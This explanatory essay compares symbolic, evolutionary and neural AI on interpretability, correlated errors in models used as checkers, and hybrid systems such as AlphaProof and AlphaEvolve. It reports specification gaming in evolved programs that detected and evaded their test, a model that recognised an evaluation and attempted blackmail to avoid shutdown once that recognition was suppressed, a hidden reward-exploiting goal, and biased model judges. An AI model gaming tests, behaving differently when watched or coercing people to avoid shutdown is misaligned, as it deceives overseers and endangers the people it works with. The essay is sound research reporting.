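Joel Lehman and many other researchers collected first-hand stories of unexpected results in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Several are cases of specification gaming:

| What researchers evolved | What they scored | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies and movements of simulated creatures that were supposed to jump | How high the block nearest the ground rose | A tall pole that kicked up its foot and toppled over |
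| A controller for an aircraft's emergency brakes | How gently the brakes worked in a simulation | A force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero |
| A repair for a faulty sorting program | Whether anything in the output was out of order | A program that returned an empty list |
| Self-copying programs | Whether a mutation sped up copying in a separate test, in which case the program was deleted | Programs that did not copy themselves in the test but did so elsewhere |

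Peter Krčah had already changed the score for the jumping creatures once. He first measured how high a creature's centre of gravity got, but some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then measured the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so that being tall would not be enough. The new score still had a loophole, which led to the toppling pole.

Charles Ofria's self-copying programs are closer to current worries about AI. He wanted to study evolution without letting reproduction speed up, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed those that copied themselves faster. The population still came to reproduce faster, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's particular inputs, and so passed the test. Ofria then gave the test the same kind of random inputs as the main environment. Some programs evolved to copy themselves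 quickly only part of the time, depending on the inputs, and a share of them still passed.

These anecdotes cannot show how often searches game their scores, because people rarely submit stories about searches that worked as intended. They do show that a system can game a score without a neural network or any understanding of the test. They also show that people can fail to predict a solution that they easily understand once they see it. Anyone who watched the pole topple could see what was wrong, and an empty list is about as simple as an output can be.

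### Tracing circuits in language models

A neural network's weights can be inspected just as MYCIN's rules can, but people can rarely say what a single weight or unit means. Researchers therefore look for larger pieces that they can interpret. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. It replaces part of each layer with a trained substitute that rebuilds the layer's output from a small number of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. It then calculates how strongly each feature influences later ones and draws the result as a graph.

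In Anthropic's best-known example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. To test whether the Texas features affected the answer or only accompanied it, the researchers replaced them with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. But Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that even those graphs captured only part of what the model was doing.

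The graphs are also hard to read. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) points out that dozens of attention components (the parts of a Transformer that move information between words) can affect a single link. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reports that full circuit tracing takes a lot of computation for long chains of reasoning, the cases where developers would most like to know whether the written reasoning matches the internal process.

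### Reading unspoken words

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a cheaper approach in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each position in a text, a language model has a vector h that its layers update one after another. The researchers measured how a small change to h at one layer affects the vector at the last layer, both at that position and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers for each layer,

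J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens multiplies a vector by J and converts the result to a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to use at some point. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither number appeared in the output.

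They checked these readings by swapping words inside the model. Suppose the directions for "soccer" and "rugby" are at right angles, and that h has a component of 3 along soccer, 0.5 along rugby and 2 along everything else. The swap changes the soccer component to 0.5 and the rugby component to 3, and leaves the rest unchanged. When Sonnet had been told to think of a sport and was about to name soccer, this kind of swap made it say rugby.

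The lens could never describe more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal vectors, and in roughly the first third of the layers its readings were mostly noise. The part it could describe still had a large influence on what the model reported, so the percentage does not measure that part's share of behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens can describe, about 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

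They also removed the lens content. Under the strongest version of this removal, Sonnet's accuracy on questions with several steps fell to nearly zero, while its scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. The lens therefore seems better at revealing step-by-step reasoning than routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not appear in the lens, and that they cannot predict which tasks will appear there. They got most of their results from Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

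### Using the lens to check and change behaviour

One experiment resembles Ofria's problem. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet was processing the early part of the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, Sonnet called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds. So recognising the test explained part of its good behaviour, which nobody could have established from the original runs.

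The lens also picked up a goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, to exploit biases in the programs that score models' answers. The words "reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 even on a simple multiplication question, and neither appeared in a model without the hidden goal. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the goal and counted those two words. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice them among many ordinary ones.

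Gurnee and colleagues also used what they had learned to change behaviour. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection if someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether the model admits that an earlier step fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so those directions accounted for most of the improvement. On a second test, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the corresponding directions raised it only to 0.23, so they accounted for a smaller share of the improvement.

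Outside checks have been limited so far. Anthropic published an *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with contributors including two neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither independently repeats the blackmail or hidden-goal experiments, which would require access to the same models.

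### What interpretability researchers doubt

A common worry is that an explanation can look right but be incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined "circuits", small parts of a network that researchers think are responsible for a behaviour. People usually judge a circuit by how closely its outputs match the full model's. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the proposed circuit gets all 100 right, they agree 90% of the time, yet the circuit explains none of the model's ten mistakes. The study found this kind of weakness in the hand-made circuits it evaluated and in most of the automated methods, which often preserved the correct behaviour but not the errors. This matters for safety because investigators most need to explain a model's errors.

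According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers also lack accepted measures of whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful, and people may accept an explanation that does not match the computation. Interventions can mislead too, since changing one part of a network may disturb others. The swaps and removals in Anthropic's work are stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone, but they could mislead in the same way.

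*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that most detailed circuit analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. Direct interventions give strong evidence but are slow, while faster methods give more approximate answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another, and describes a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and reliably controlling it. It presents these as open problems rather than fundamental barriers. The Anthropic work supports some of that optimism because it covers models that people use, but nobody can yet use such tools to rule out a hidden goal.

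### Comparing systems of similar size

Method alone doesn't explain why MYCIN was easier to understand than a language model, because MYCIN was also small and covered one subject. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, only a few expert systems had thousands of rules, and by 1989 XCON seems to have been the only system of its kind with more than 10,000. A language model has billions of weights and deals with almost any subject. The hand-built neural network for exclusive-or, by contrast, has only nine numbers, and anyone can check it in a few minutes.

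The scores below are judgements from the evidence above, since no accepted scale exists.

| System | Readable parts | Understandable whole | Predictable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic: MYCIN, about 600 rules | High | Fairly high | Fairly high within its subject |
| Symbolic: XCON, 6,200 rules | High | Fairly low | High on ordinary orders, low after changes |
| Partly evolutionary symbolic: Eurisko | High | Medium | Low |
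| Evolved: a short formula | High | High | High |
| Evolved: Thompson's circuit | Low | Low | High for the two tones, low under new conditions |
| Connectionist: exclusive-or network, nine numbers | High | High | High |
| Connectionist: a current language model | Low, but better with new tools | Low | Medium on familiar tasks, low in new situations |

Size explains much of this pattern. The tiny connectionist network is easier to understand than XCON, a large symbolic system. Method matters too, because Thompson's evolved circuit was small but still hard to explain. Evolved systems are not generally more transparent than deep learning systems, so people who want more transparent AI have little reason to favour them, unless the evolutionary search is restricted to forms that people can read.

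As symbolic systems grew, their written rules still helped people find the cause of a failure, but were less help in preventing one. Each rule in Eurisko had a name and could be read, so Lenat could trace a strange result to a rule called H59 and then protect the code it had exploited. Someone investigating a misbehaving language model has to find the relevant parts before examining them. But the readable rules had not let Lenat foresee the problem, and XCON's engineers struggled to make changes because they, too, had trouble predicting what their rules would do.

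Better tools could narrow this difference. The Jacobian lens made some of Sonnet's intermediate steps readable without altering the model, much as MYCIN's HOW command made a chain of rules easy to follow. Researchers could test the difference directly by giving people two systems that do the same task equally well, one rule-based and one a trained network, along with the best tools for inspecting each. Participants would predict what each system does with unfamiliar inputs, then edit it to correct a fault and predict the side effects. For now the tasks would have to be narrow ones that a rule-based system can do well.

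## Do similar models share remedies or share failures?

A method for finding or fixing a flaw in one network is more useful if it also works on others. If two models fail for the same reason, one repair may fix both. Until someone finds that repair, though, they tend to fail on the same cases, so checking one against the other won't reveal those mistakes.

Suppose three AI systems check software for faults, and a fault gets through only if all three miss it. Each system misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if half of each system's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss the same 5% of faults. Each also misses about 5.3% of the remaining faults, and if those misses are independent, they add only 0.95·0.053³, or about 0.014%, to the total. About 5.0% of faults then get through, some fifty times more than if all the misses were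 independent. Testing the systems one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 10% of faults.

A fourth checker with the same blind spot would barely help. One that missed 30% of faults independently of the others would cut the total missed to 1.5%. Repairing the blind spot instead would cut it to 0.014%, and if the checkers are similar enough, the developer may need to work out the repair only once. But the blind spot is hard to notice. When misses are independent, at least one of the other two checkers catches 99% of the faults that any given checker misses, so its developer keeps learning about its weaknesses. With the shared blind spot, the others catch only about half of those misses.

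### Do networks learn the same features?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's theory that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that images, texts and sounds are partial views of one underlying reality, and that networks come to represent that reality in similar ways as they grow and improve, even if they differ in design, task or type of data.

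Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether two models place the same items close together. One such measure, also used in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), counts shared nearest neighbours. A researcher might give two models the same 1,000 pictures, list each picture's ten nearest neighbours in each model, and count how many appear on both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1% by chance. A score of 30% would be far above that, but most neighbours would still differ.

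*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that other researchers have translated one model's vectors into another's using only the geometry of each set, without any matched examples. This would be hard if the two models had organised their data in unrelated ways.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds. In their view, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains, some of the apparent convergence may come from a growing number of chance correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that better performance is linked to greater similarity only when researchers measure overlap between neighbours, and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards. There is good evidence for some similarity, but much weaker evidence that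 all capable networks are approaching the same representation of the world.

Even perfect similarity on this measure would not let a developer copy a repair directly from one model to another. Suppose model A represents harmful intent along the direction (1, 0), and model B holds the same points rotated by 90 degrees, so its harmful direction is (0, 1). The distances between points are the same in both models, so every point has the same neighbours. A vector (3, 4) in A becomes (−4, 3) in B. Removing A's harmful direction from B's vector leaves (0, 3), which deletes the harmless part and keeps all of the harmful part. The developer has to translate the direction into B's coordinates first, and any error in the translation weakens the repair.

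### Moving a safety method to another model

A procedure transfers between models more easily than a direction does. The training methods from Chen and colleagues' study carried over to larger models, and the Jacobian lens worked on several Claude models and an open one. The researchers trained the larger models afresh or calculated a new lens for each network. Reusing a procedure saves them from inventing a new method, but they still have to apply it to each model and check the result.

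Other evidence for shared remedies is weaker. The experiment that suppressed emergent misalignment by removing a few internal directions used a single Qwen model, so developers may not find equally useful directions in other model families. Chain-of-thought monitoring can weaken even from one OpenAI model to the next, because it depends on a behavior that GPT-6 Astra has partly lost.

Two remedies can also overlap without anyone intending it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give the example of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The developers of unlearning proposed it as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but later research found that the two work in similar ways. As with the three checkers, two safeguards that fail on the same requests give little more protection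 than one. If every developer adopts the same safeguard, an attacker who gets around it in one model may be able to get around it in others.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Economists and computer scientists use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Koch and Peterson's monoculture concerned the methods researchers study rather than the systems people use. The obvious danger of a shared algorithm is that a sudden change in conditions makes it fail for everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even under normal conditions.

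In their model, two firms hire one person each. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, which makes its mistakes independent of the other firm's. Or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

In an example with invented numbers, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. The probability of any ranking is proportional to q^d, where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, so a smaller q means greater accuracy. The staff have a q of 0.5 and put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, while the algorithm has a q of 0.46 and does so 59.8% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

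| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 1.236 each. They would have got 1.241 each if both had kept their staff, because a second, independent list gives an underrated candidate another chance. The best candidate goes unhired 11.6% of the time when both firms use staff, and 12.7% when both use the algorithm.

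The general proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well using the algorithm or staff. A firm that uses staff does better when its rival also uses staff, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. So both firms would do better if both used staff than if both used the algorithm. This stays true if the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, which is enough to make each firm strictly prefer the algorithm.

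The effect is real but can be small. In the example, the loss is about 0.5%, and it disappears once the algorithm's q drops below about 0.45. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with a loss of about 4%. They also describe a standard ranking model in which sharing a list makes no difference, and a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate independent one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to that market's overall welfare.

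Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have overstated the problem with firms sharing an algorithm. A common complaint is that a shared algorithm can shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms rank them. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. They add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking. They accept that diverse algorithms provide more information, but point out that a single algorithm combining them could do at least as well, if building one proves practical.

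The argument about fixed numbers of jobs does not apply to safety checks, because the number of faults that get past three checkers isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan say that if every firm hired anyone above a set score, more people would find work when firms used different algorithms. Safety checks often work the same way, with each checker flagging whatever looks dangerous enough. Their point about detection, that one algorithm is easier to audit than many, applies better. It is the same advantage as having to work out a repair only once.

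### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure avoids counting two accurate models as similar just because both answer correctly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
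|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Some pairs of models gave the same answer to almost every question that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of these questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

More accurate models also had more similar errors. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average will agree on their errors 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company adds only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models vary more in origin, the same accuracy difference adds 5.0 points, a shared company adds 6.6 and a shared base architecture adds 7.6. Using models from different companies therefore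 helps to avoid shared errors to some extent, but it may help least with the best models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. Instead, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, in which each firm filled one position, firms hired the best people when they all used recent models. Those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

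Goel and colleagues used a measure they call CAPA,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer and c_exp is the agreement we would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose that questions have four options and each model gives the right answer 70% of the time. Independent models would both be right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 0.3·0.3/3, or 3%, so c_exp is 0.52. If they actually agree 64% of the time, κ is 0.25. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probability a model gives to every option, so the measure also reflects how confident each model was.

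Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. κ rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They suggest this may be because developers use similar data for that training.

They then asked nine models to judge free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. A developer who uses one language model to supervise another may therefore get inflated scores if the two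 are alike, even if different companies made them.

Differences between models were also useful in training. When a small model labelled data for a larger one, the larger model's accuracy rose on average from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small model's 79.2%. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models initially made different mistakes.

This is good evidence that changing the supplier does not guarantee an independent check. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that similarity caused the biased marks or the smaller training gains. Both studies rely mostly on multiple-choice questions and date from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover today's leading models or the long tasks that AI agents now do.

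### What counts as independent

We should expect some agreement between models just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Within each half, their errors are independent. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, so a baseline calculated only from overall accuracy predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 58% of questions. The actual figure is 66%, which gives a κ of 0.19 under the formula above.

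Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that allows for difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which a model's chance of giving the right answer rises with

a_i·θ_j + d_i

Here θ_j is the ability of model j, d_i is how easy question i is, and a_i is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones. On Helm, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, some correlation remained, and the models formed groups that seemed to match their developer and model family better than skills such as mathematics or reading.

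But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model shares a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. They demonstrated this with programs that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Forty of the programs were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests' errors seemed unrelated when the forests were analysed alone, but adding other kinds of model revealed the mistakes they shared. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. The small correlation on Helm could therefore mean that the models are independent, or that they are too alike for the method to detect the errors they share.

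The choice of baseline matters less to someone who only wants to know how many faults get through. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models fail on the same 13% of questions, rather than the 9% their accuracy alone would suggest, whether the cause is difficulty or a blind spot. The cause matters when a developer decides how to catch those faults. A different kind of checker might catch faults that are hard only for language models, but it will not help with faults that are hard for any possible checker. A developer cannot tell the two cases apart using data from language models alone.

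### New data or a different approach?

Models that learn from the same data might all make the same mistake for two broad reasons. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors that come from random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights, from errors that come from the data. Retraining with new random choices can fix the first kind but will usually repeat the second.

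Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can judge fairly only if its training data includes someone from that group. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and every model trained on that sample may then reject everyone in it. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. If three models are each trained on 1,000 separate records, there is a 5% chance that the group is missing from all three samples. Pooling the 3,000 records and training every model on them gives the same 5%, because the chance depends on the total amount of independent data.

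Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this. The amount of data needed to bring the chance of a joint error down to γ grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). The proof covers every method that learns only from the sample, so replacing a neural network with an evolved program would not help in such a case. A hand-written rule might help, because its author could know about the group from another source. This is a good argument for adding symbolic components, but only where people know something that is missing from the data.

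Changing the network's design may also help. Goel and colleagues took two seven-billion-weight Falcon models, a Transformer and a Mamba model, and measured how similar each was to Transformers from other companies, before and after training to follow instructions. A Mamba model reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer lets every word draw directly on every other.

| Models compared | κ before | κ after |
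|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon Transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that an alternative like Mamba may not be enough to increase diversity. The first column partly supports them, since the two Falcon models are the most similar pair in it. But replacing the Falcon Transformer with the Mamba model reduces the similarity to Llama and Mistral by 55–63% in all four comparisons. After instruction training, the Falcon Transformer is also more like the other companies' Transformers than like the Falcon Mamba model. Architecture therefore seems to matter quite a lot, although these comparisons involve only one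 Mamba design, and the two Falcon models may also differ in accuracy or training data.

The census experiment supports the same conclusion. Jo and colleagues trained all their real models on the same data, yet the random forests shared mistakes that became visible only when compared with other kinds of model. So changing the method can change the errors even when the data stay the same.

None of these experiments includes a hand-written or evolved system, so we cannot tell from them whether leaving deep learning would reduce shared failures more than changing the data or the network's design would. A direct comparison would pair one trained checker with several others in turn, each differing from it in only one respect: its data, its architecture or its whole approach. Researchers would choose second checkers of similar accuracy and count the faults that both checkers in each pair missed.

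A formally verified program may be a good second checker because it tends to fail for different reasons. The program that limits the insulin pump's doses can fail if its assumptions about the patient are false, but misleading patterns in the network's training data don't affect it. Like the independent checker that missed 30% of faults, it could be useful even if it caught fewer problems than another language model would. A developer who asks a language model to write the specification could lose that advantage, because the network and the rules meant to restrain it might then share an oversight.

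## How complete is the convergence, and will it last?

Symbolic and evolutionary methods remained in use after most of the field moved to deep learning, some of them on their own. A March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) notes that engineers still use solvers to check computer chips, software and communication protocols. Solvers are programs that search for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. This kind of reasoning is much less fashionable than generative AI, but it can guarantee its results.

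Other symbolic and evolutionary methods are still used in systems that also contain a trained network. These hybrids make it hard to say how far the field has converged, since a paper about one could count as deep learning or as something else.

### A network that suggests proofs

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, writes mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. To prove a statement, it repeats a short cycle:

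- A trained network reads what remains to be proved and suggests several next steps.
- Lean rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic. A valid step either finishes the proof or replaces the goal with simpler ones.
- A search program follows the most promising lines until no goals are left.

The network then trains on the proofs that Lean accepted, so its suggestions improve. To give it enough practice, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful, because a proof of the altered statement is still valid.

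Like the Logic Theorist in 1956, AlphaProof works backwards from a theorem to simpler goals. But it learns which steps to try, whereas Newell and Simon had to write heuristics. This can greatly reduce the search. For example, ten stages with 50 possible steps each give about 10^17 sequences to try, but only 59,049 if the network narrows each choice to three.

In July 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and the programs took up to three days on some of them.

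The hybrid did not stay ahead for long. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, by writing proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. But OpenAI went back to Lean in 2026 to check proofs its model had already found for open problems. As networks got better at finding proofs, the checker became less necessary for the search and more useful for deciding whether to believe the result.

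### A language model that mutates programs

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, as essentially evolutionary. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and asks a language model to change them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best correct ones join the population.

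According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system is also designed to keep the population varied. It can let several populations evolve separately, or use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind. For example, if a long program scores 80 and a short one scores 60, a search that kept only the highest scorer would delete the short program. MAP-Elites can keep both, in case the short one leads to a better program.

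The biggest difference from Koza's genetic programming is that a language model proposes the changes, and it has learned from human code which ones are likely to make sense. Koza's system swapped branches of programs at random, and most random changes make a program worse.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, tables of numbers that are central to both physics and deep learning. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the ordinary way takes 4·4·4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice, first to 2×2 blocks and then within them, takes 7·7 = 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices. For matrices with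 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds take 48^6 multiplications instead of 49^6, about 12% fewer.

All three approaches contributed to AlphaEvolve's work on multiplication methods. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve designed much of a program that uses gradient descent to search for these methods, and one set of changes took 15 mutations. So a neural network proposed the code, an evolving population improved it, and the final product was an explicit algorithm that anyone can check with algebra.

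The *AlphaEvolve* white paper reports improvements to 14 matrix multiplication algorithms. Buntz (2025), in *Why Google DeepMind’s AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future*, also reports a new way to pack 11 hexagons and a 0.7% gain in the working capacity of Google's data centres. The method does not seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, although the two systems ran under different conditions.

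People still have to specify what an evolutionary search should look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Krčah had the same problem with his jumping creatures, and generating better mutations does not solve it.

### Evolving the weights themselves

AlphaEvolve changes programs but does not change the language model's weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution to change the weights. They revived Rechenberg and Schwefel's evolution strategies for fine-tuning, which developers usually do with reinforcement learning.

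In each round, the program makes N copies of the model and adds random changes σ·ε_i to the weights of copy i, where σ sets their typical size. It scores each copy's answers to get a reward R_i, then moves the original weights θ towards the changes that did well:

θ ← θ + α/(N·σ) · Σ R_i·ε_i

Here α sets the step size. Qiu and colleagues first rescale the rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they absorb the division by σ into α.

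In this invented example, the model has only two weights.

| Copy | Random change ε | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, −0.3) | +1 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.9) | +1 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.5) | −1 |
| 4 | (−0.4, −0.7) | −1 |

The weighted sum is (2.8, 0.8). With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the program multiplies it by 0.025, so the weights move by (0.07, 0.02) without the program ever calculating a derivative. The first weight rises more because both successful copies had raised it and both unsuccessful ones had lowered it.

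Since each copy yields only one score, most researchers assumed the method could not work with billions of weights. Earlier experiments used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies, and they suggest this may be because useful changes to a trained language model lie in relatively few directions.

They tested the method on Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100·(6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of their seven models, with the best of three reinforcement learning setups for comparison.

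| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Every method had the same number of training evaluations. The comparison somewhat favoured reinforcement learning, because the researchers tuned its settings for each model but used the same evolution settings for all models.

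A second experiment is more relevant to safety. The researchers rewarded a model for short answers without directly rewarding correct ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for drifting away from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never produced such strings, even without the penalty.

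Qiu and colleagues think the reason is that evolution strategies raise the average reward of many slightly different copies of a model. Suppose a trick earns 1.0 with exactly the right weights but 0.2 after small changes to them, while an honest solution earns 0.8 before the changes and 0.75 after. Reinforcement learning may settle on the trick, but evolution strategies will favour the honest solution. If so, evolution strategies protect only against fragile tricks. Ofria's self-copying programs cheated their test reliably enough for evolution to spread the behaviour. Qiu and colleagues also tested only one task and one model, and they say they have no direct evidence for their explanation yet.

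These results came from models that gradient descent had already trained, so evolution supplied only the last stage of training. In November 2025 Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with evolution strategies, though nobody has trained a leading model this way. They also reduced the computation the method needs. An ordinary random change to a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 16.8 million random numbers, but they could build theirs from as few as two lists of 4,096 numbers.

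### A vindication of symbolic AI?

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) traces neuro-symbolic hybrids from early AI to recent successes and calls them the most promising path to combining pattern recognition with dependable reasoning. It rejects the idea that "scaling is all you need", because large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. Marcus has also argued that chatbots that write and run code vindicate neuro-symbolic AI.

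Others see the same systems as deep learning with tools. They can argue that a mathematician who uses a calculator is still doing the mathematics, and that proof checkers existed for decades without winning Olympiad medals until neural networks were added. The Olympiad results of 2025 support this view, since language models overtook AlphaProof without using its proof checker, Lean. The results also fit Sutton's bitter lesson, although Lean contained only the rules a proof must obey, not advice on how to find one.

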